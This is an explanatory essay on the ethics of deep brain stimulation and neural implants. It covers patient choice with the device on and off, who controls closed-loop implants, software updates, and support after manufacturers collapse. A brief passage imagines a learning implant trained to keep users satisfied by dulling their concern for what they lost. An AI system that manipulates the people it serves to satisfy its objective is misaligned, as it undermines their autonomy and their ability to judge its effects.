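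Following the earliest choice has the same weakness and gives her the least time to reflect. It would also require a change in the law. Meier and D'Sa say little in its favor, and seem to include it more for completeness than as a serious recommendation.

The fourth strategy takes more work. A clinician writes down Ruth's choice and her reasons word for word, changes the device state, waits for the effect to settle, and asks again. Ruth sees her first answer only after giving her second. For a fair comparison, the clinician would then have to switch the device back and let her respond to the second set of reasons too. Her choices in the two states may still differ, and she has no neutral state in which to settle the matter, because the stimulator is always either on or off.

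Still, unlike the first three, this strategy gives Ruth evidence about how the stimulator affects her. She doesn't need to be in a neutral state to use it, just as someone who knows they buy too much food when hungry can take a shopping list even while hungry. Ruth might read her two answers, recognise the low mood in one of them, and give that answer less weight. Or she might decide that her pessimism was a fair view of a hard operation.

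The fifth strategy is to look for a treatment Ruth would accept whether the stimulator is on or off. The surgeons might offer the larger operation with more help during recovery. If she agreed to that in both states, the discrepancy would no longer matter. But such a treatment doesn't always exist, and Meier and D'Sa warn that surgeons could remove so many alternatives that Ruth has little left to choose between.

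Ruth's doctors should also try adjusting the stimulator so that it controls her movement without lowering her mood, which is not one of the five strategies. The Dutch patient had no such setting, but Ruth might. If adjustment fails, the fourth strategy is the best place to start, because it leaves the decision with her and doesn't depend on the order of her appointments. Meier and D'Sa decline to say which strategy is best in general, because they would have to say which of her preferences is authentic.

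Ruth can also refuse to do any of this. Meier and D'Sa insist that clinicians may inform and advise patients with capacity, but may not make a change of settings a condition of accepting their decision. That seems right, since people without implants don't have to prove they would make the same choice in a better mood.

These strategies help less when the decision is about the stimulator itself. If doctors had consulted the gambler in his usual state, they would have asked him about his settings while those settings kept him from caring about his losses. Meier and D'Sa acknowledge another difficulty with psychiatric patients. A few hours without stimulation may be too short to show what a person with depression would want once the illness returned, while a few weeks could cause a relapse.

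### Instructions to a later self

While the stimulation is off, the gambler could tell his doctors to turn it down if he starts gambling again, even if he objects at the time. People sometimes call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

The best argument for honouring such an instruction is that, with the device off, the gambler understands what gambling has done to his family and knows that he will stop caring about it once the device is on. If his doctors wait for him to ask for help, he may lose everything first. Overriding his later objection would carry out his own considered plan to prevent an effect he had foreseen.

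The best argument against enforcing the earlier instruction is that the person who now objects has to live with the result. He may have learnt something since he gave it, or changed his mind, as people are entitled to do. A man who dreaded stimulation beforehand might find that he likes his life with it. If he still has capacity, an old document is a poor reason for his doctors to overrule him.

Whether the instruction should bind him therefore depends largely on his capacity when he objects. If he can understand and weigh what the gambling is costing him, his present decision should count. If he can't, the earlier instruction is better evidence of what he wants than anything he says while gambling. His capacity may be hard to assess, because a man who can describe his losses fluently may seem more capable than he is. A useful instruction would name warning signs, such as secret loans, and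 a person who should ask for the assessment.

Glannon compares the Dutch patient's choice to an advance directive, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they later lose capacity, for instance through dementia. He notes that the Dutch patient lost capacity as soon as the stimulation resumed, rather than gradually, and that his doctors could restore it by turning the stimulation off. Because they could restore his capacity, the case for a permanent instruction is weaker. They could ask him again, whereas doctors rely on an old document from a person with advanced dementia because they can no longer ask.

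Asking him again would confine him to bed each time, though, so he might reasonably agree to one review a year but refuse monthly ones. Glannon would let him refuse all reviews if he had capacity when he did so. It would be wiser for the doctors to keep the option of a review if he seemed to be suffering on the ward, since he could not have known in advance how bad that would be. Trial participants who agree before surgery to give up an implant also bind their later selves, but they do it for the sake of someone else's study.

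### Neither state is automatically the real one

One simple answer is that the person without stimulation is the real one. Many people find this plausible because the off state seems to be what remains without the artificial influence. Meier and D'Sa write that switching off the device returns patients to how they were before the implant, apart from permanent effects such as scarring.

The medical evidence doesn't show that switching off the device returns every patient to their original self. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can rebound to a worse state than before surgery. A patient with Parkinson's who switches off the device has a more advanced disease than before surgery and may be taking less medication. The patient may never have been in that state before, so it is odd to treat it as their original self. Illness also influences what people want. The Dutch patient's wish to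 move again was a response to Parkinson's, but nobody would dismiss it as inauthentic for that reason.

Treating what a person wants while the device is on as what they really want works no better. It would suit someone who feels like themselves again after a stimulator has lifted a long depression, but it would also mean accepting the gambler's indifference to his family's savings as genuine.

Schermer suggests that a changed outlook is a person's own if they know how it came about and approve of it afterwards. It would be reassuring, she says, if they also approved beforehand, or with the device off, but this is not necessary. Her view fits Mr B., who could not have approved in advance of loving Johnny Cash but was happy with the result. It fits the gambler less well, because he might have said he didn't mind even if someone had explained that the stimulator had caused his gambling. Schermer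 could reply that he was unable to appreciate what he was approving, but then whether the outlook is his own depends on his capacity rather than his approval.

*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, by Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, bases authenticity on a person's values over time instead of how they feel at one moment. On such a view, the gambler's behaviour would be out of character if he had cared for decades about supporting his family and still did whenever the stimulation was off. The Dutch patient's doctors could have asked whether he had always valued his independence.

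This approach is the most useful of the three, because friends, old letters and past decisions can show what someone has long cared about. It works less well for someone like Mr B., who had been ill since boyhood. It can also give relatives too much power to decide who the patient really is. For example, a man may be entitled to start taking risks even if his wife is right that he never used to. In the same exchange of papers, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017) advises families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because people can feel alienated when others impose values on them.

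## Who should hold the controls of an implant that adjusts itself?

Ruth's doctors could ask her to decide once with the stimulator on and once with it off. A closed-loop implant may start and stop hundreds of times a day, so nobody can ask its user about every change. Somebody has to choose its rules in advance, and the same person or someone else may be able to change them later.

### One patient, 300 doses a day

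*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood and whom drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help. The researchers first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain and spent ten days finding out which signals went with her worst moods and where stimulation relieved them. Surgeons then implanted NeuroPace's RNS System, the epilepsy device, with one lead in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and the other in part of the brain's reward pathway.

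The treatment had four steps:

1. Sense: the first lead records electrical activity in the amygdala.
2. Classify: the device checks the last two seconds of the recording for fast rhythms called gamma activity. If they are stronger than a fixed threshold, it registers a detection.
3. Stimulate: the second lead delivers one milliamp of current for six seconds.
4. Learn: the researchers compare the detections with the woman's own mood ratings and change the detector's settings if the two don't match.

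The researchers spent about two and a half months adjusting the detector before they turned on the stimulation, and the implant did none of the learning itself. If an implant carried out the fourth step alone, its user and doctors could end up with rules that none of them had chosen.

The woman's score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 before closed-loop treatment to 14 after 12 days of it. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. She was only one patient, though, and the study had no control group.

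The researchers limited her to 300 doses a day, or 30 minutes of stimulation in total, because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep. She reached the limit on 81% of days, at about 7.40 p.m. on average, and the count reset at 7 a.m. So on a typical day she received a dose roughly every two and a half minutes until evening, then none for more than 11 hours.

### Why she could not approve each dose

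To approve every dose, the woman would have had to answer a question every two and a half minutes from breakfast until evening. She would also have learned from each question that the device had just found a sign of depression, which is not a neutral message. The researchers chose bursts too weak and short for her to feel, so that treatment would not interrupt what she was doing. When they tried a stronger current or different contacts, she noticed the stimulation, and in some tests it worked less well.

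Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease can be even faster. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the single-threshold mode of Medtronic's system responds to bursts of brain activity that last little more than half a second, which is too short for anyone to read a message. The two-threshold mode updates every two and a half to five minutes. That leaves time for a question, but asking one at every update would mean 12 to 24 questions an hour.

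The user can still consent to the rule that produces the doses, much as someone who sets a thermostat agrees to a temperature, not to each burst of heating. But a person in a cold room can tell that the thermostat has failed, while the woman could judge only by her mood whether her detector was working properly.

### What later trials and approvals have added

Closed-loop treatment for psychiatric conditions was still experimental. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a January 2025 review, found only five studies, each with one to five participants. Two studies concerned obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the others concerned depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg wrote in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (July 2025) that no regulator had approved any form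 of deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression.

A continuing trial of the same approach to depression should show whether the sensing is necessary. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* reports that participants will receive closed-loop stimulation in one phase and fixed, intermittent stimulation in another, without knowing which is which. The comparison matters because a simple timer might have worked as well for the woman, who reached her daily limit so often that she received the same total dose on most days. If so, she and her doctors could agree on the whole day's treatment in advance.

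Parkinson's patients can already get adaptive stimulation outside a trial. Medtronic (2025) announced approval in the European Union and the United Kingdom in January 2025, a month before the American approval. Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced European certification for its adaptive system in July 2026.

The main trial of Medtronic's system enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on fixed stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that those who tolerated both adaptive modes tried each for 30 days. The main test was whether they kept most of their "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were well controlled and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. The pass rate was 91% in the two-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode, although the researchers set the pass mark after the trial began.

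Koeglsperger and colleagues report that in the two-threshold mode, 22 people had more good hours than on fixed stimulation and 13 had fewer. They also note that about a third of those enrolled dropped out of the analysis because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too weak to guide it. Since doctors can't yet predict who will benefit, a patient needs an easy way back to fixed stimulation.

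### Four ways to share control

The table compares four arrangements. A real device can combine them, and Medtronic's Percept does.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| The user can veto what the device does | The power to stop something unwanted at once | Constant alerts, or a veto when the user cannot think clearly |
| The user adjusts the device within a clinician's limits | The user's knowledge of how they feel from hour to hour | Using stimulation to chase a pleasant feeling |
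| The clinician alone sets the limits | Safety when more stimulation is tempting | Long waits for a change, and a doctor's view of what mood is normal |
| The device acts alone | Speed, and freedom from thinking about the illness | Mistakes that nobody notices |

A veto can apply to a single change or to the whole adaptive mode. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020), one researcher suggested the first kind. The device would alert a patient when it detected involuntary movements and was about to reduce stimulation, and the patient could override it. That could work for a few changes a day, but not for 300. Another researcher described trials in which patients could switch from the adaptive mode to conventional stimulation whenever they liked. Letting patients switch modes is more practical, and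 for someone at risk of withdrawal syndrome it is much safer than an off button alone.

How far users should be able to adjust the device depends partly on where the electrodes are. Some of the researchers would give people with essential tremor more freedom than people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose electrodes may stimulate the brain's reward circuit. People with those electrodes might want more stimulation to improve their mood, as did the German man who asked to be a "little happier".

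The depressed woman's clinicians set her limits. They had a good medical reason for the cap, which was to protect her sleep, but another patient might accept a worse night for a better evening. Clinicians can also have too much control. One researcher wanted safeguards that would require doctors to get the patient's permission each time they changed the stimulation. Another saw the value of a button that would let a doctor turn a device down remotely in an emergency, but was uneasy about doctors having that power.

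An implant that adjusts itself can respond to an ordinary event as if it were a symptom. One researcher imagined a patient enjoying a family wedding. The implant classifies the patient's happiness as hypomania and changes the stimulation, and the patient's depression or obsessions return during the celebrations. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that the heartbeat and body movements can also contaminate the brain recording and wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, a study of eight patients, reports that such interference made some devices adapt wrongly. Six of the eight patients still chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

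The approved Parkinson's systems still depend on clinicians, who choose the thresholds and have to recheck them as the disease and the medication change. For most people with Parkinson's, it is probably best for the clinician to set a range and for the patient to have some freedom to adjust within it, along with a button that returns the device to a fixed level. A narrower range is justified when the electrodes are in the reward circuit, but the patient should still have the button.

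### Patients wanted less control after surgery

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, found that patients wanted less control over their implants after living with them, although the researchers had expected them to want more.

Researchers recruited 52 people with Parkinson's between 2009 and 2011 and interviewed them before surgery to implant a stimulator, then three and six months after it. Each person rated, from 0 to 10, how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings and how much control they felt they had over their life. By six months, when 45 people remained in the study, the desire to control the settings had fallen and the sense of control over life had risen. The two changes tended to go together, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.31), and neither was related to how much the person's movement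 had improved.

The interviews suggest why. Of the 39 people with complete recordings, 19 gave reasons before surgery for wanting to control the settings, and 12 did six months afterward. The number who gave reasons for leaving the settings to the clinic rose from 21 to 30, and some people gave reasons for both. Many said they trusted the team's expertise, and some feared they might hurt themselves or break the device.

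The study does not show that patients would be happy to let an algorithm decide, because none of the stimulators was adaptive. The patients who gave up control gave it to clinicians they knew and could argue with, and they could still turn the device off. Before surgery, several had said the on/off button would give them no control at all, but six months later they felt that it put them in charge. Most of the patients were white men, and six months is a short follow-up. Twelve of the 39 still had reasons for wanting to run the device themselves, so a clinic that followed the majority's preference for every patient would disappoint about a third of them.

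People with psychiatric implants may feel much the same. Merner and colleagues cite earlier focus groups and interviews in which most people who had DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder did not want sole or primary control of their settings.

Patients may also judge a device by things a trial doesn't measure. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of participants in the Medtronic trial preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer good hours than fixed stimulation. They may have valued steadier symptoms or a stronger sense of control. Some may also have liked the idea of a newer treatment, because they knew when they were on it. Either way, a clinician who chose the mode from the symptom diaries alone would have overruled many of them.

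### What researchers and developers worry about

Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom were working on trials of adaptive DBS. When asked about ethical problems, 57% raised patients' autonomy and control over stimulation, 65% automatic adjustment and programming, and 74% informed consent. The most common concern, raised by 91%, was the privacy and security of brain data. These percentages count how many researchers mentioned each issue and don't measure support for any arrangement.

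One researcher doubted that patients could fully consent to moment-by-moment changes, because it was "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Others were less concerned, and one said that patients seemed to understand how their devices were set and trusted the people who controlled them. That fits what the Cleveland patients said, although researchers are not neutral judges of whether their own patients trust them.

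van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues (2024), in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, held four focus groups with 19 people who work on cochlear implants, visual implants and speech BCIs. These developers hoped that AI would make users more independent, but they also saw how its predictions could take control away. A cochlear implant might suppress background noise in a café when its user wants to hear the conversation at the next table. If the AI guesses wrongly, it gets in the user's way, and one developer would rather let people choose what to listen to.

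Omissions may be harder to notice than mistakes. Developers of visual implants have pointed out that an AI system might leave something out of the picture without the user knowing it was there. Users could more easily learn what a device misses if its software only traced the edges of objects. A less capable system can therefore give its user more control, because its failures are easier to predict.

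Speech BCIs can produce fluent but wrong sentences, so van Stuijvenberg and colleagues discuss a veto that would let the user block a sentence before anyone hears it. But checking every sentence would slow the conversation, and speed is one of the main reasons to use such a device. Casey Harrell might reasonably want to check a message to an employer but not a joke at dinner.

### The NeuroGuard argument

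In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas ask when an implant supports its user's autonomy, which they define as the ability to make and carry out decisions in line with one's own values. They begin with the debate about nudges, such as putting salad where people in a cafeteria will see it first. Writers on nudges usually ask whether people can notice the influence, whether it leaves their reasoning intact, and whether they can easily resist it.

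Kiener and Douglas apply these tests to an imaginary epilepsy implant called NeuroGuard, which predicts seizures and prevents them with electrical pulses. Its AI learns from the user's brain activity. An app shows the user each planned pulse and lets them block it. Their first user, Maria, used to have a seizure every week and now has one or two a year. She is also less anxious, so she thinks more clearly about her situation. NeuroGuard passes all three tests, and Maria has more control over her life than before.

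However, the tests do not always give the right answer. Another user, Maya, finds the warnings almost as disabling as the seizures, so she chooses a "Stealth Mode" that prevents seizures without telling her. She can no longer notice or block a pulse, but this is how she wants to live. Daniel, by contrast, finds a setting that makes him feel deeply calm and keeps turning it up until the search for calm takes over his life.

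Kiener and Douglas respond by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. Users should know in general what the implant does, because without that knowledge they can't decide whether to keep it or stop it. They need to know about each pulse only if the information helps them. This answers the problem of the 300 daily doses well, because the depressed woman could understand and accept the rule without hearing about every use of it.

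Kiener and Douglas's hardest case is Alex, a student. When he studies for too long, NeuroGuard stimulates his brain so that he feels tired and wants to rest. He finds the urge hard to resist, but he has fewer seizures and would not have rested otherwise. They compare the device to a guardrail that keeps him on a path he has chosen. They conclude that how easily a person can resist an influence is only an "imperfect proxy" for whether it respects their autonomy.

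That conclusion is right, but Alex is a doubtful example of it. On the night before an important exam, he might sensibly accept a higher risk of a seizure for two more hours of study. A device that makes him sleepy takes that choice away, and he may not realise it, because the tiredness feels like his own. Maya at least chose Stealth Mode after discussing it with her doctors. Alex would need to have agreed to this kind of influence in the same way, and to be able to suspend it.

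A fourth consideration, from Kiener and Douglas, is whether the implant itself has produced the user's consent to keeping it. They imagine a pianist whose mood implant has dulled his love of music. When the device later makes his fingers clumsy, he doesn't mind and agrees to keep it. He may well have the capacity to consent, but Kiener and Douglas think his doctors should discuss the decision with him several times, or weaken or pause the device while he decides. The concern is even greater for an implant that learns, because if its designers trained it to keep users satisfied, it might do so partly by making them care less about what they had lost.

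### A seizure that affects the veto

Some seizures cloud a person's awareness before anyone else can see that something is wrong. Suppose Maria is cooking when the app warns her that a seizure is coming, but her awareness is already clouded and she taps "block" without understanding the message. None of Kiener and Douglas's cases involves a seizure that impairs the user's judgement at the moment of choice.

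NeuroGuard still passes all three tests. Maria could see what it was about to do and could easily stop it, and the seizure, not the implant, impaired her reasoning. But an easy veto protects a person's autonomy only if the person is able to use it, and obeying Maria's tap would defeat her settled wish not to have seizures, especially beside a hot stove.

The obvious remedy, disabling the veto whenever NeuroGuard predicts a seizure, would let the device's own prediction determine when its user may overrule it. If the prediction were wrong, Maria would lose her veto while she was thinking clearly and had good reason to use it. The same difficulty arises in formal models of AI shutdown.

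A better solution would be for Maria to set a rule while she is well. During a warning, a single tap would not block the pulse. If she tapped again ten minutes later, the automatic mode would turn off, whatever the device predicted. After a false alarm she would receive a few pulses she didn't want, a minor harm compared with a seizure in the kitchen. The delay would work less well for Alex, because a pulse that made him sleepy could still affect his judgement ten minutes later.

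### Changing the device without touching the switch

All of these arrangements depend on the device continuing to follow the rules its user agreed to. But whoever can update its software can change those rules without changing how the on/off button works.

The depressed woman's detector shows how small such a change could be. It registered a detection when gamma activity passed 0.8% of the device's measuring scale. If a future implant of this kind accepted updates over the internet, the manufacturer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms or save battery power. Users would then receive fewer doses. They would not feel the difference, and the app would correctly show that the device was on. Any who became depressed again might blame the illness, as two patients did in the depression trial that secretly switched off stimulators.

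An update could also widen the range of currents, remove a user's buttons or change what happens when the user pauses the adaptive mode. The manufacturer might have good reasons for any of these changes, and they might help most users. But a change that helps on average can still leave some people worse off, as the two-threshold mode did for the 13 people who had fewer good hours in it.

Banning updates would be worse. Muñoz and colleagues want manufacturers to find and fix security weaknesses, because unauthorised access to an implant could let a stranger harm its user. Manufacturers can reasonably release a repair quickly and explain it afterwards if it leaves the treatment unchanged. An update that alters when the device stimulates, how strongly, or who can adjust it is closer to a new prescription. Kiener and Douglas's distinction also applies here. A user may not need to know about each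 pulse, but a new rule for delivering pulses changes what the implant does in general, so the user should be told about it and agree first.

The user's clinician should also be able to test the new version and restore the old one if it doesn't suit the user. That would give people with implants roughly what Replika's earlier users got when the company let them return to the previous version. But the manufacturer would have to keep several versions safe and working at once. The developers in van Stuijvenberg and colleagues' study acknowledged that supporting older versions is difficult, and a company that goes bankrupt may not support any version at all.

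## What happens when the manufacturer stops supporting the device?

An implant usually keeps working when its manufacturer collapses, but problems arise later if a part breaks, the settings need changing, or a hospital needs safety information that nobody is left to provide. The best-documented example is Argus II, a retinal implant that the Californian company Second Sight sold for about $150,000. More than 350 blind people worldwide received one of the company's implants.

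### Argus II

The user wore glasses with a small camera and a video processor on the belt. The processor reduced the picture to 60 black-and-white points, and 60 electrodes on the retina turned these into flashes of light. European regulators approved the system in 2011, and the FDA approved it in 2013. Some users could make out the white stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled to see basic shapes.

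Strickland and Harris investigated Second Sight's decline for IEEE Spectrum in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). On 18 July 2019, the company wrote to users that it was phasing out Argus, its eye implant, to concentrate on Orion, which stimulates the brain instead. It promised to keep its full support team and a supply of parts. A former engineer told Strickland and Harris that the company had nothing more to do with Argus after that.

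On 30 March 2020, Second Sight announced that it would wind down. It laid off 84 of its 108 employees, according to BioWorld, and within weeks most of its equipment was up for auction. It did not tell its patients. The company survived, raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021, and announced in February 2022 that it would merge with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug implants.

Barbara Campbell's implant failed years before this collapse, although her story is often told as a result of it. In 2013, after four years of using the system, she was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard three beeps and her artificial vision vanished. Second Sight was still in business and tried to repair the system, but couldn't. Campbell decided that surgery to remove the implant was too risky, so it is still in her eye.

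Terry Byland, the only person with a Second Sight implant in each eye, could still use both in early 2022. "As long as nothing goes wrong, I'm fine," he told Strickland and Harris. In 2016 and 2017 the company had told him about new software that would raise his 60 points to about 250, but it never came. He learned of the company's troubles secondhand.

The collapse did more direct harm to two other users. Ross Doerr developed severe vertigo in early 2020, and his doctor ordered an MRI scan to rule out a brain stem tumour. Hospitals had instructions to contact Second Sight before scanning anyone with an Argus, but nobody at the company answered. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, but he still didn't know whether he had a tumour. Jeroen Perk, who used his system for up to nine hours a day, dropped his video processor in November 2020 and it shattered. He asked other European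 users for help, and by February he had a working system again, thanks to a patient who had stopped using theirs and a doctor with a spare processor.

After Strickland and Harris contacted Second Sight, the company wrote to users and clinicians offering "virtual support" and a limited stock of processors and glasses. It could not repair or replace the implants themselves. Adam Mendelsohn, who was to run the merged company, told the BBC he intended to make the users' situation one of his priorities.

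That 2022 letter still appears to be the most specific public offer to Argus users. The merged company, Vivani Medical, put Second Sight's technology into a subsidiary called Cortigent. MedTech Dive reported that Cortigent had seven employees in December 2024 and admitted that the layoffs had made it harder to support users. Vivani Medical spent $2.6 million on this side of its business in 2025 and $24.9 million on drug implants. In July 2026 it agreed to merge Cortigent with ClearOne, which had sold its conferencing business. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, notes that Cortigent's auditors doubted it could stay in business, and that the planned $10 million to $15 million in new funding would probably cover only the early stages of preparing Orion for a larger trial.

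Nobody seems to have published how many Argus implants still work. The FDA had required the company to follow its trial participants for up to ten years, but Vivani Medical says the data collection stopped in 2020 with the agency's approval, the same year the company lost its support team.

### The man who repaired his own implant

Autonomic Technologies (ATI), a start-up in San Francisco, made an implant that sits in the cheek and treats cluster headaches, which are rare and extremely painful. When the user holds a remote control against the skin, the implant sends electrical pulses into a bundle of nerve cells, which can stop an attack or make it milder. Drew reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the company had collapsed by the end of 2019, leaving more than 700 people with the implant.

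The patients' remote controls still worked, but they and their doctors lost the software for adjusting the stimulation. The battery in each remote would also eventually wear out, and ATI had not designed it for users to replace.

Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, used to have as many as eight hour-long attacks a day. He has repaired the remote's charging port and replaced its battery several times. The battery was an unusual type, and when the American company that made a suitable one stopped producing it, he had a Chinese company make one to order. His insurers first advised him not to tamper with the device, but paid for the parts once he had convinced them he was qualified. He knows he can't fix everything that might go wrong.

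Timothy White, another user, was a medical student when he got his implant. He found a migraine drug that suppresses his headaches, but he has to take three times the recommended dose and worries about the long-term effects. Both men relied on professional training that most of the other 700 people presumably lacked.

A new company, now called Realeve, announced in late 2020 that it had bought ATI's patents. Two years later it had not helped either man. Its then chief executive said it could not market the treatment or provide support without regulatory approval. Realeve later got permission to supply existing users in Denmark and hoped to start in the second half of 2023, but Möllmann-Bohle lives in Germany. Finding a buyer for the technology therefore does not ensure support for existing users if the buyer has to seek regulatory approval again.

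Accounts of why ATI closed also differ. The University of Basel's magazine Uni Nova reports that the company ran out of money, while the trade publication Neurotech Reports blames regulatory fraud. The cause made no difference to the users, but it could matter to an insurer asked to pay for their care.

### When nobody will pay for a battery

Carol Seeger received a deep brain stimulator for depression in a trial at Emory University in 2012. The treatment worked until the battery ran out. The manufacturer, Medtronic, had not gone bankrupt, but the insurance from her wife's job would not pay for the operation to replace the battery. Neither would Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, which generally covers deep brain stimulation only for approved uses, and depression is not one of them.

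The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that Seeger went about four months without a working device and sank back into a depression that made her fear for her life. Replacing a battery can cost more than $15,000 without insurance. Seeger's research team argued her case, the hospital's fund for poor patients paid most of the bill, and she paid a few thousand dollars herself.

Brandy Ellis, who had the same treatment at Emory in 2011, is on her third battery. Her insurer has paid each time, but nothing obliges it to pay again. She says she would have signed any consent form, because she was facing death and nothing else had worked, so a better form would not have protected her much. The FDA does not require a trial's plan to cover long-term maintenance, though it has sometimes asked for this.

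Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, an ethicist at Harvard, was leading a project to bring companies, insurers and researchers together to solve this problem. The project had received about $987,800 from the US National Institute of Mental Health when the Trump administration cut its funding in May 2025. The cut delayed work that might have spared another patient four months like Seeger's, though it did not stop anyone's stimulator.

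Research grants keep some implants running. Jennifer French, who lost the use of her legs in a snowboarding accident, joined a trial at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland in 1999. Her implant lets her stand and step. No company ever sold it, and it has failed four times. Each time, the researchers found the parts and arranged the surgery, using money from further trials. If that funding ended, a broken wire could leave her permanently unable to stand. The university also uses grants and a shrinking stock of old components to support people with Freehand, a hand-movement implant whose manufacturer closed in 2001 after about 350 people had received one.

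### What counts as abandonment

Device abandonment had no agreed definition until 2024. Okun, Marjenin and colleagues developed one in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, following a Royal Society meeting in September 2023. They searched PubMed, a medical research database, for English-language articles on abandoned, removed or faulty nerve and brain stimulators. Only seven of the 734 articles they found were relevant. Eleven people, including ethicists, doctors, engineers and two people with implants, then agreed on a definition based on those articles and their own experience.

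Under their definition, any one of four failures can count as abandonment:

1. Not telling patients, when they consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that none exist.
2. Not meeting reasonable responsibilities for that support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
3. Not dealing with an immediate need, such as an infection or a programming problem, that could make the device unsafe or less effective.
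4. Ending a failed trial when the consent process did not cover future access to the device and the organisers have made no reasonable effort to help those who benefit keep it.

A failed trial is not in itself abandonment. Okun and colleagues expect researchers to warn participants that a trial may stop, tell them when it does, and direct them to other treatment.

Under the definition, Doerr's missing MRI information fits the third failure, and Perk's missing processor probably fits the second. Campbell's case fits neither, because her implant broke and the company tried to repair it. Byland's missing upgrades are harder to place, because he was still getting what he had been using but not the upgrades he had been led to expect.

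The definition's weak points are the words "reasonable" and "labelled lifetime". A manufacturer chooses what to put on the label, subject to its regulator, so a cautious label could shorten the duty. The definition also leaves open who has to act. Seeger clearly needed a battery, but her manufacturer, hospital, insurer and research team could each have thought somebody else should pay. Okun and colleagues argue that insurers have to be part of any solution. They also acknowledge that the literature was sparse, and several of them had financial links to device companies, which is hard to avoid in a field this small.

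### How PRIMA survived its first owner

PRIMA, the retinal implant that went on sale in Europe in 2026, could have been abandoned like Argus. Daniel Palanker of Stanford University invented it and licensed it to Pixium Vision, a Paris company that once planned to merge with Second Sight. By October 2023 Pixium was under court protection while its main trial was still running, according to Edison Group's *Pixium Vision* (2023). On 31 January 2024 the Paris Commercial Court rejected an investment firm's plan to buy the business and ordered Pixium's liquidation, as Pixium Vision (2024) announced. Rani (2024) reported in April that the court had since approved a sale to Science Corp., which acquired PRIMA's intellectual property and related assets for an undisclosed price.

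Science Corp. got PRIMA certified, and in November 2026 it raised $400 million to expand in Europe and prepare for an American launch, according to *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026). A buyer could expect to make money from PRIMA. It had a promising trial under way and a much larger market than Argus, because macular degeneration is far more common than the inherited disease Argus treated. Argus users needed rescuing just as much, but their device had lost money even at a price of $150,000.

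In October 2026, Science Corp. announced results from three years after surgery. Fourteen of 18 patients could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart with the device than before. The average gain was 29 letters, compared with 24.5 after one year. Three serious adverse events occurred after the first year, and the company attributed none of them to the device alone.

The trial had implanted 38 people, but only 27 were available for the three-year safety assessment and 18 for the vision tests. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), cautions that the 20 people without a vision result did not necessarily have failed implants. It adds that the higher average does not show that the original group improved, because the missing people may be those who did badly.

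The success rate could be anywhere from 37% (14 out of 38), if none of the 20 patients with missing results would have passed the 15-letter test, to 89% (34 out of 38), if all of them would have. The announcement gives no reasons for the missing results. Patients with this disease are mostly over 60, so some may have died or become too ill to travel. Pixium's liquidation also fell within the follow-up period and may have disrupted some visits. The 78% is not directly comparable with the 80% success rate after one year, because the one-year rate counted anyone who gained ten letters.

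These results show that some people kept useful vision through a bankruptcy and a change of owner. PRIMA's design probably helps, since users can replace the glasses, which power the chip, without surgery, but someone has to keep making the glasses.

### Which remedy would have helped whom

Doctors, engineers and patients have proposed several protections, most of which Drew describes. In escrow, an independent party holds something, such as money or computer code, and releases it if the company fails. The table compares the main proposals with the cases.

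| Remedy | Who could have benefited | What it would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Software and safety documents in escrow | ATI users who needed new settings; Doerr, whose doctors needed MRI advice | Worn batteries and broken parts |
| A reserve of spare parts | Perk and Möllmann-Bohle | A fault in the implant itself |
| Insurance or a trust fund | Users who need a replacement, repair or removal | Seeger's bill, if it pays out only when a company fails |
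| Common connectors | People whose implant has a close competitor | Argus and ATI, which had none |
| A right to repair | Möllmann-Bohle, who had to argue with his insurers | Repairs that need surgery or rare skills |

The safety documents are the easiest to deposit. Second Sight could have left its MRI instructions with a regulator or a professional society at almost no cost, and Doerr's doctors could then have consulted them without having to reach the company. Software is harder, because somebody has to maintain it and have permission to use it on patients. For a speech decoder like Casey Harrell's, the deposit would also have to include the trained network and the tools for updating it, or the code might be useless within months.

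Spare parts would have prevented Perk's three months without sight, but batteries deteriorate in storage and stocks run down, as they have in Cleveland. Publishing designs would also help. Hunter Peckham, who developed Freehand, plans to publish the specifications of his team's new implants so that others can copy them. If the specifications of Möllmann-Bohle's device had been published, he could have ordered a battery made to them instead of searching the internet for one that fitted.

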